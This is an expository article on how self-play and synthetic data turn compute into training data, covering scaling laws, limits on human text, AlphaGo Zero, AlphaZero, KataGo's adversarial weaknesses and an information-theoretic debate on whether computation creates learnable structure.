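# Self-play and synthetic data: how compute is turned into training data, and what that does to the question of credit

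## Compute, data and the dispute over which drove progress

Self-play and synthetic data both involve training an AI system on examples made by a computer. In self-play, a program produces its own examples, most familiarly by playing a board game against itself repeatedly. Synthetic data is the broader term for any training example produced by a program or model, such as an essay by a language model or a worked solution to an algebra problem. Either one lets a developer use computer time to produce training data that other developers have to collect from people or from the world.

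Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI's recent progress is due mostly to larger datasets or mostly to cheaper computation. Both sides treat data and computation as separate inputs. When developers can use self-play or synthetic data to turn computation into training data, it is less clear what the two sides disagree about.

### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce the trained model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a 2024 interview with the director of the research group Epoch AI, Filan explains a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. Sevilla estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra model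 took around 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but warned that his guess could be off by a factor of five.

Language models process text as tokens, fragments that average about 80% of an English word. Most of their training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, something scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining needs text to imitate, but reinforcement learning can work without examples of right answers if there is a way to score the model's attempts.

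Our World in Data (2026) measures dataset size by counting each distinct training data point once, however often it is used. A hundred photographs of birds count as a hundred data points, even if the model trains on them ten times.

### Two explanations of the same success

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the best-known case for data in their 2009 paper *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that speech recognition and machine translation had done better than apparently easier language tasks because people routinely transcribe and translate for their own reasons, so a vast record of inputs and correct outputs already exists "in the wild". No such record exists for sorting documents by topic or marking the grammar of a sentence, so somebody has to pay experts to make one. They also held that simple statistical models with a great deal of data beat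 elaborate models with less. One of their examples is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that fills a hole in a photograph with pixels from other photographs. The algorithm gave poor results with a library of thousands of pictures but did quite well with millions.

Google had by then acted on the idea. In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Google Research announced the release of word-sequence counts from just over a trillion words of public web pages, about a million times the size of the Brown Corpus that an earlier generation of language researchers had used. Google presented the data as a way for research groups to take part whatever their computing resources. Halevy and his co-authors ended their article by telling readers, "Now go out and gather some data, and see what it can do."

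The case for compute starts with the fact that the ideas are old. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers had the fundamentals of neural networks by the 1950s but for decades lacked the processing power to do much with them. Chips went from 37 million transistors in 2000 to 2.3 billion in 2009, and graphics processors proved well suited to neural networks. In 2012 AlexNet became the first neural network to enter the ImageNet image-recognition contest and the first entry to get its error rate below 25%. Hwang argues that even if the data had been available earlier, the lack of computing power would still have held neural networks back. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the most quoted statement of this view, which remains current. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* opens with "Compute scaling is the key to AI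 progress", and lists data and algorithms among the other crucial factors.

Hwang's counterfactual is sound but incomplete, because the same argument applies to data. AlexNet needed ImageNet, which paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had labelled by hand. Without labelled images, it would have learned nothing, however fast the chip. Hwang also credits the accumulation of large datasets with part of the revival.

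An experiment at Google shows how hard it is to separate the effects of compute and data. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) noted that processing power and model size had grown every year since AlexNet, while the largest standard image dataset had stayed at about a million images. They trained on 300 million. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. This suggested that the field had been neglecting data, but the gain also depended on model size. On one object-detection test, the extra data added 3 percentage points to the score of a 152-layer network and only 1.87 to that of a 50-layer network. The team also ran short of compute. Their full schedule called for about ten passes through the images, but they stopped after four, which had already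 taken about two months on 50 processors.

In both explanations, data is something developers collect. An algorithm assigned the labels in the 300-million-image set, but it derived them from web pages, links and clicks that people had produced. Developers also gather data in the compute-first view that Sevilla gave Filan in 2024, which was that compute was the "taut" constraint on AI and data was not, because developers with more chips would find ways to gather the data they needed.

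### How a model's quality depends on each

For language models the relation between the inputs has a mathematical form. The first piece is a rule of thumb for training compute:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model does about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. In an example Sevilla gave Filan, 400 trillion tokens times 20 trillion parameters times six comes to about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

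In this rule, D includes repeats, so a second pass over the same book raises C without enlarging the dataset. C also leaves out the compute used to obtain the tokens. That omission is harmless when the tokens are scraped web pages, but when a model wrote them, a full account of the compute would have to include the FLOP used to generate them.

The second piece is a law that predicts how well the model will do. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2022, in a study known by the name of the model it produced, Chinchilla. They had trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this curve to the results:

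L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for a finite amount of training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow.

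The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the original curve did not fit them. Hoffmann's team later confirmed one cause: a setting in their fitting software had made it stop too early. Rounding in the published figures did further damage. The refitted law is

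L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The exponents are fairly secure, with standard errors of about 0.02, but the constant B is much less certain, at 2085 ± 1293. The correction matters in practice because developers can use the law, together with C = 6ND, to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants imply about 20, with parameters and tokens growing in proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that its recommendations held.

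With these constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 per parameter), is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.974. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens would lower it by about 0.017. If the text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens and the model grew without limit, the middle term would approach zero and the loss would approach about 1.892. Under this law, getting below 1.892 would require more text, however much compute went into a larger model.

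The law adds its two penalties, so doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. That may be too simple, since Sun and colleagues found the opposite in their image experiment, on their own measure. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that couples parameters and tokens, and this formula predicts held-out training runs better than the additive law in most of the comparisons reported. In one set of runs, the error for model sizes beyond the fitted range fell from 1.48 to 0.47. The additive law is still the usual starting point, and small errors in it would not remove the ceiling that a fixed stock of text imposes.

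### How much human text there is

That ceiling matters in practice because the supply of text is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for the quality of the text and for training on the same text more than once. They projected that if datasets kept growing as they had, language models would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval).

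The date depends on how developers choose to train. Many "overtrain", giving a smaller model more text than the 20-to-1 ratio recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta's Llama 3-70B was overtrained tenfold. Overtraining by a factor of five would exhaust the stock by 2027, and overtraining by a factor of 100 would have exhausted it by 2025. Developers can also keep enlarging the model while the body of text stays fixed. Using a simple model based on the Chinchilla law, Villalobos and colleagues found that this would let developers use up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off. This is the same ceiling as in the previous calculation, at a larger scale.

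These estimates have changed before. In 2022 the same group put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected models to use it up by 2024. It later revised that view because carefully filtered web pages proved as good for training as books and scientific papers, or better, and because models could tolerate several passes over the same text. Developers had learned to get more out of existing text by processing it more heavily, so the size of the "stock" already depends in part on how much computation they are willing to use. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* also counted images, video and audio, and estimated that the total would be equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. That fifty-fold range is too wide to be a useful forecast, though even its low end is above the central estimate for text alone.

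Both estimates mention synthetic data as a way past the limit. Sevilla recalled that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in 2024, enough to roughly match the text of the whole indexed web in ten years, but he added that the output would have to be useful for training. At the time, Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had been shown to work reliably only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding. The scaling law cannot settle whether generated text is useful, because its D counts collected tokens and its fitted constants do not measure the value of a generated one.

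### Compute as a substitute for data

Hwang described this exchange of compute for data in 2018, before the supply of text became a concern. In Part IV of his paper, "Computational Power as Data Substitute", he observed that recent research in some domains was reducing the need for real-world data and increasing the role of computing power, and he named three lines of work.

Hwang's first example of computation substituting for data was simulation. Researchers can train a virtual robot arm to pick up virtual objects, then transfer what it learns to a real arm. The virtual arm needs no warehouse or maintenance, so it can complete far more trials. His second example was self-play, as used by AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi without any record of human games. In such settings, Hwang wrote, computational power replaces the availability of data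 as "a primary rate limiter of progress". His third example, meta-learning, uses computation to design the learning system itself. He did not count it as a direct substitute for data, since it only reduces the amount a system needs.

He thought neither simulation nor self-play was "all-purpose". A simulation works only where it resembles the real problem closely enough, and he considered a robot in a physical space far easier to simulate than group social behaviour or an ecosystem, where the underlying forces are poorly understood. Self-play needs a task in which competition between two agents generates the right kind of experience. He therefore expected automation to advance faster where compute could stand in for data, and the gains to go largely to technology companies that already owned a great deal of compute. A firm with decades of records on farm machinery, for example, might find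 that a rival could simulate the machinery instead.

Hwang's conditions point to a requirement of conversion, which here means spending compute to produce training data that a developer would otherwise have to collect. Conversion always starts from something the compute did not produce, called outside input below. For the robot arm, this is a simulator with accurate physics; for AlphaZero, it is the rules of the game. Hwang's list does not include text written by language models, now the most common kind of synthetic data, and it is much less obvious what the outside input for such text might be than it is for chess.

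His claim that compute is the rate limiter means only that more of it would speed up progress, which is also Sevilla's point about taut constraints. It doesn't show that compute deserves the credit for what a system has already learned, just as a bakery with plenty of flour and one oven is limited by the oven but still makes its bread from flour.

The first question is what training data a developer can produce with compute, how much of it, and what outside input this requires. The second is what happens to the dispute between the data-first and compute-first explanations of progress when some of the data is itself a product of compute.

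## Self-play in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Board games are the clearest case of turning compute into training data, because a computer can play a whole game and work out who won without human help. Programmers used this long before deep learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he worked on at IBM in the 1950s and 1960s, introduced what is now called temporal-difference learning, in which a program moves its estimate of a position towards the estimate it reaches later in the same game. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s and reached master level by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues review this history in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper that introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. They note that the earlier programs still needed hand-designed input features, and that in Go the same methods had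 reached only a weak amateur level.

DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through self-play. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero trained only through self-play, without human games.

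### One training cycle

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position s and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The network's parameters start out random, so at first neither output is informative.

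The program does not simply play the move with the highest p. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out 1,600 lines of play from the current position. Each of these simulations works its way down a tree of the positions examined so far. At every position it takes the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took this move, and the sum under the root runs over all the moves b available in the position. P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, Q(s,a) is the average of the v values found further down that branch, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high P early. As a move gets more visits, the second term shrinks, and whether the search keeps returning to the move depends on Q. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in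 the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the new v in the averages of all the moves that led there.

After 1,600 simulations, the program counts how many went through each possible first move. Each move's share of the simulations becomes its probability in a second list, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks its move at random in proportion to π, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that unlikely moves have some chance of being tried.

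When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Each position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets, the search probabilities π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third, a regularisation term, keeps the parameters small so that the network does not just memorise its recent games.

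Suppose, as an invented example, that a position has three reasonable moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search favors the second move, with visits split 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The second term of the loss is then about 1.09, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. If the network also predicted a v of 0.2 and the player lost, the first term would be (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. Training reduces both terms by making the second move more probable and lowering v for positions like this one.

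The improved network then plays the next batch of games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version replaced the best version so far only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match between them. The best version generated games 25,000 at a time, and training used the latest 500,000.

### Why the target is better than the player

The network can improve by learning from games it played itself because π comes from the network combined with a search, while p comes from the network alone. Suppose the network favours a move that loses a group of stones five moves later. To get p right, it would have to recognise the danger from the present position. The search can play out those five moves, using the exact rules of Go, and evaluate a board on which the stones are already gone, which is easier. It then includes the result in the average for the original move.

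Averaging evaluations across many positions in a Monte Carlo tree search also helps because individual errors tend to cancel. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with alpha-beta search, the method of traditional chess programs. Alpha-beta search assumes best play by both sides and so passes a single value up from the bottom of the tree, where one large error can decide the move.

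Search made the finished program much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 with search. This overstates the gap between p and π during training, because the rated program had five seconds for each move and the training games allowed about 0.4 seconds. Training teaches the network to produce in one evaluation something close to what previously took 1,600, and the next search starts from this improved network.

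Search alone would not be enough, because it relies on the network's value estimates, v, and badly wrong estimates would mislead it. Training on the results of finished games, z, corrects those errors. Since the rules of the game determine z, the network's estimates cannot drift indefinitely away from who actually wins.

### The three-day and forty-day runs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice from random parameters, with a larger network the second time.

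| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Size of network (residual blocks) | 20 | 40 |
| Positions processed in training | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Match opponent | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
| Result over 100 games | 100–0 | 89–11 |

The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. It had overtaken AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and in the match it ran on four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The version trained for forty days faced a harder opponent, AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had hand-designed features.

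To compare self-play with learning from human data, the team trained a network of the same design on amateur games from the online server KGS, then tested it on professional games. It picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the network from the three-day self-play run and 51.3% for the one from the forty-day run. Even so, the self-play program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won the professional games, but the paper's table gives it the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

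So imitating people and playing well are different goals, and self-play pursued the second. It is harder to conclude that human games are worse training data in general, because the human-trained network learned from single moves by amateurs, while self-play used a search of 1,600 simulations to produce its targets. A fairer comparison would use human games with the same search applied to every position. AlphaGo Master came closer to that, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero by a much smaller margin.

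Better network design also contributed to the 100–0 result. The team trained four network designs on the same two million self-play games. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's type of network to a residual network, a design from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the move and value predictions in one network added about 600 more. Together, the two changes added around 1,200 points with the data held fixed, compared with a gap of 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and the forty-day program.

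### AlphaZero and where the compute went

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separately trained network for each. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reports that AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against the leading shogi program, Elmo, and 61% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. Training took about nine hours for chess, twelve hours for shogi and thirteen days for Go. The paper's 2017 preprint lists 44 million self-play games for chess and 24 million for shogi, with 800 simulations for each move.

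Nearly all the hardware used in AlphaZero's training produced data, with 5,000 TPUs generating games and 16 training the network. The ratio of chips is about 300 to 1, but the 16 were of a newer generation, so this is not an exact ratio of compute. The preprint gives different figures, with 64 training chips and a Go run of only 34 hours.

By a rough calculation, generating the games in the three-day AlphaGo Zero run took several hundred times as much compute as learning from them. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the run's 4.9 million games contain about a billion positions. At 1,600 network evaluations per move, choosing the moves took about 1.6 × 10^12 evaluations. Training processed 1.4 billion positions. Counting operations as in C = 6ND, each took about as much compute as three evaluations, so training took the equivalent of about 4.2 billion.

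Training compute figures therefore depend heavily on whether they include generating the games. The totals for Go programs below include this step. A developer who downloaded the finished games could train a similar network with less than 1% of the compute and would describe the project as learning from a large dataset.

### What the compute did not supply

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, but its paper lists knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero that would have to be replaced before the program could learn a different game. Most of this knowledge comes from the rules of Go, which the program uses to find the legal moves, work out the position that follows each move, and decide when a game is over and who has won.

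The rules of Go are enough to simulate the game perfectly. Placing a stone has exactly one result, which a computer can calculate with very little computation, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. The simulator for Hwang's robot arm, by contrast, only approximated the physical world. Both Go players also see the whole board, and one player's win is the other's loss, so a single number describes the outcome for both.

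Even the win condition needed some human work. People usually stop playing Go when both sides agree who controls what, and the customary scoring methods are not well defined if they stop before settling the boundaries. AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version that a program can apply to any final position.

The network takes in the board as a grid, and its structure came from work on image recognition. AlphaGo Zero also used one piece of human knowledge about Go, that a position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, to turn every position into eight. This multiplied the training data with very little extra compute. Chess has no such symmetry, so AlphaZero did not use it, even in Go. AlphaZero's 61% score against AlphaGo Zero shows that the extra knowledge was not essential, but the two training runs differed too much to show how much compute it had saved.

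No one gave AlphaZero examples of good moves, so it is not obvious where its knowledge came from. The main obstacle to self-play with language models is that few tasks outside games have both a simulator that needs little compute and an indisputable winner.

### How much skill the compute buys

The compute needed to reach a given playing strength fell quickly after AlphaZero. DeepMind's own Go run had taken about 41 TPU-years, and ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, had taken about 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which also started from random play and used no human games. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after training on fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days, a total of 1.4 GPU-years, or about one-fiftieth of the compute.

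Part of the saving came from dividing compute better between the two targets. A game of Go yields search probabilities for every move but only one result, so learning v benefits from many quick games. Learning p benefits from deep searches, because a shallow search rarely departs from the network's initial prediction. AlphaZero compromised by using the same number of simulations for every move. KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and used only the deep searches as training examples. Without this change, training to the same level took 1.37 times as long.

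A larger gain came from getting more information out of each finished game. A loss shows that something went wrong but not where. KataGo's network also had to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board, so a mistake in one corner produced a correction for that corner. Removing these extra predictions increased training time by a factor of 1.65. The rules already determined who owned each point in a finished game, so the added training signal required no extra games.

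Some of the saving in compute came from human knowledge. One of the features that Wu supplied marks "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the board. Beginners learn them early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late in training. Without the features and shortcuts specific to Go, training took 1.55 times as long. Self-play usually uses compute in place of human input, but here human input reduced the compute needed.

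Multiplying the factors for the six changes Wu tested gives about 9, well short of 50. He suspects that the short test runs understated the benefits, and attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. The overall figure is therefore better established than its breakdown. It still shows that reaching the same strength at Go can take very different amounts of compute, depending on how well the developer uses it.

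Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, using boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

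Jones then varied how much the trained networks searched when they played. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search during a game, down to the point where the program hardly searched at all. More search can also replace training, so a developer who expects to play only a few games can train less and search longer for each move, while one who expects to play millions should train more. The extra search during a game produces no training data, so a program can gain some of the strength that seems to come from a larger self-play dataset without having one.

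These boards are small, and on the largest of them Jones's best networks played perfectly after a few hours on one GPU, so more compute could not improve their play. Go is far too large for that limit to matter, and we shouldn't expect the 10-to-15 rate to hold exactly there. But in Go too, the same level of skill can be reached with different amounts of training compute and different numbers of games.

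### StarCraft and the need for human games

Removing human data worked less well in StarCraft II, a computer game where players manage an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from both human games and games between its own agents (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). It reached Grandmaster level and ranked above 99.8% of human players.

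AlphaStar relied considerably on human play. Its first training set consisted of 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), and imitation alone produced an agent rated above 84% of human players. AlphaStar then trained through self-play in a "league" of agents, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), the system periodically reset these specialist agents to the version trained on human games, to keep the league's strategies varied.

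*AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only when training began with human demonstrations, even though each agent's training covered, by a figure it quotes, up to 200 years of real-time play. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations produced good play, but not the best. Two differences from Go probably matter. AlphaStar did no planning by search, so it had no equivalent of π, a target reliably better than the current player. The number of possible actions is also so large that an agent acting at random would almost never find a sensible strategy. Human replays guided the agent towards the parts of the game worth exploring.

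### Positions that self-play missed

Self-play left weaknesses in Go programs that nobody noticed for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves, so that they would exploit it instead of imitating it. The most successful adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

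It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing them. It was otherwise weak enough that amateurs could beat it. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, often until the move before. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

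In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, KataGo still misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones, which a novice can learn to handle. The likely reason is that a self-play program generates only the positions that its own style leads to. KataGo rarely built such rings when playing itself, so the network had few examples to learn from, and more games in the same style would mostly have produced more of the same positions.

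KataGo's developer responded by adding the missing positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the attack, and that fraction grew as Go players online found further variations. This put a very small amount of human knowledge back into the training data. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it was winning again, taking 47% of its games against the defended version.

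*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. A new adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist it. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, then beat that program in 81% of games at a moderate level of search.

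The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. The team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The ring attack still worked. Tseng and colleagues concluded that self-play itself was a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays opponents of its own strength and style is under little pressure to explore. They inferred this by elimination and did not test it by training a program another way.

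More compute may still be able to fill the gaps. Researchers used compute to find them, after changing the opponent, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training against adversaries might eventually make KataGo too hard to exploit in practice. But the number of games is a poor measure of what a self-play dataset contains. KataGo had played many millions of games and still learned something new from a few hand-written positions.

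## Whether computation can create information

AlphaZero learned to find good chess moves without anyone showing it one. According to one mathematical objection, this should not happen, because a computer can only copy, rearrange or discard the data it starts with, so any training examples it makes contain nothing the developer did not already have. Two theorems support the objection, one from Claude Shannon's information theory and one from the theory of computation. Both theorems are true, so the dispute is over what they imply about learning.

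### The two theorems

Shannon measured information by the uncertainty it removes. The entropy H(X) of an unknown quantity X is the average number of bits it takes to communicate its value, which is one bit for a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X;W) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Let W be what a model should learn about, X the data that people have collected about it, and Y any data that a computer makes from X without looking at W again. The data processing inequality is

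I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Suppose W is a coin toss and X is the report of a witness who is right nine times in ten. The report lowers the uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to about 0.47, so I(X;W) is about 0.53 bits. A computer can translate the report or write a thousand variations on it, but someone who reads all thousand will still be wrong one time in ten. Adding random choices doesn't help, because they have no connection with the toss.

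The other theorem is about single objects and needs no probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a very small K, while the record of a million coin tosses almost always has a K of about a million bits. For any computable transformation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

K(f) is the length of the shortest program for the transformation, and c is a small constant that does not depend on x. To print f(x), a computer can run the shortest program for x and pass the result to the program for f. The constant c covers the code that joins the two programs. The output is therefore never much more complex than the input plus the transformation.

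*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) applies these theorems to AlphaZero. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm in a short program, but the finished network has tens of millions of parameters. If the random choices in training come from a pseudorandom number generator, which expands a short seed into a long random-looking sequence, the whole run is deterministic. A short program can therefore print the weights, so their Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of that program, however much compute it takes to run.

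Even more oddly, by Shannon's measure, training gives AlphaZero no information about the best move in a chess position. The rules determine that move, so its entropy is zero, and its mutual information with AlphaZero is therefore zero both before and after training. The data processing inequality holds trivially, since both sides are zero.

### An observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues accept both theorems but reply that the theorems describe an observer with unlimited computation. For that observer, the rules of chess are enough for perfect play, because a short program can follow every line to the end of the game and pick the best move. The program's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so nobody can run it. For anyone with a real computer, having the rules is very different from having the result of thousands of TPU-hours of self-play.

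A pseudorandom generator turns a seed of k bits into a longer sequence of n bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is still at most k bits, since an observer with unlimited time could try every seed. But if the generator is secure, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) can distinguish the sequence from coin tosses. For such an algorithm, the output contains almost n bits of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove this on the assumption that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved but much of modern cryptography relies on.

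Apparent randomness is no use as training data, so they divide information into a random part and a structured part. Take every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible values of a dataset X and runs within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the program's length in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's predictions, and it shrinks as the predictions improve. Making the program longer is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds. The two parts are then

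S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

H_T, the time-bounded entropy, is what remains unpredictable. S_T, the epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), is the amount of structure an observer with time T must learn in order to predict the data efficiently. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program improves on the short one that gives every sequence the same probability. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if a long program predicts it much better than a short one does.

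An earlier framework, predictive V-information, had already made information depend on the observer's resources. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes it as a framework in which computation can also "create" information. Finzi and colleagues object that the framework limits the compute for making predictions but not for finding a good predictor, and that it measures only unpredictability.

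Their proofs are much stronger for randomness than for structure. They show, again under a cryptographic assumption, that some data has epiplexity growing at least as fast as the logarithm of its length. This is very little, and the proof does not produce an example. They think it is likely, but have not proved, that a short generating program can yield data whose epiplexity exceeds the program's length by any margin. The claim that computation creates large amounts of learnable structure therefore rests mainly on experiments.

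### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and measure how much a network absorbs in training. The simpler of their two methods is

S ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i))

Z_i is the i-th batch of training data, P_i is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M is the finished network. The sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose five batches take 50, 40, 34, 31 and 30 bits to encode just before the network trains on them, and the finished network would need 30 bits for each. The excess is 20 + 10 + 4 + 1 + 0, or 35 bits. With random data, the loss stays flat and the area is zero. With a very simple pattern, the loss drops almost at once and the area is small. The area is large only when the loss keeps falling over a long stretch of training.

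This estimate, from prequential coding, is a heuristic because it is the difference between two upper bounds, which is not necessarily a bound itself. Requential coding is more rigorous but takes 2 to 10 times as long. It trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify those samples to someone who has the student. The prequential figure is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank most of the tested datasets similarly, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than any single figure in bits.

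The time limit T covers the learner's training compute, 6ND, and the compute for running the trained network on test data, but not the compute for generating the data. Epiplexity is therefore an estimate of what a learner can get from a dataset, regardless of how much compute the developer used to make it.

### Three cellular automata

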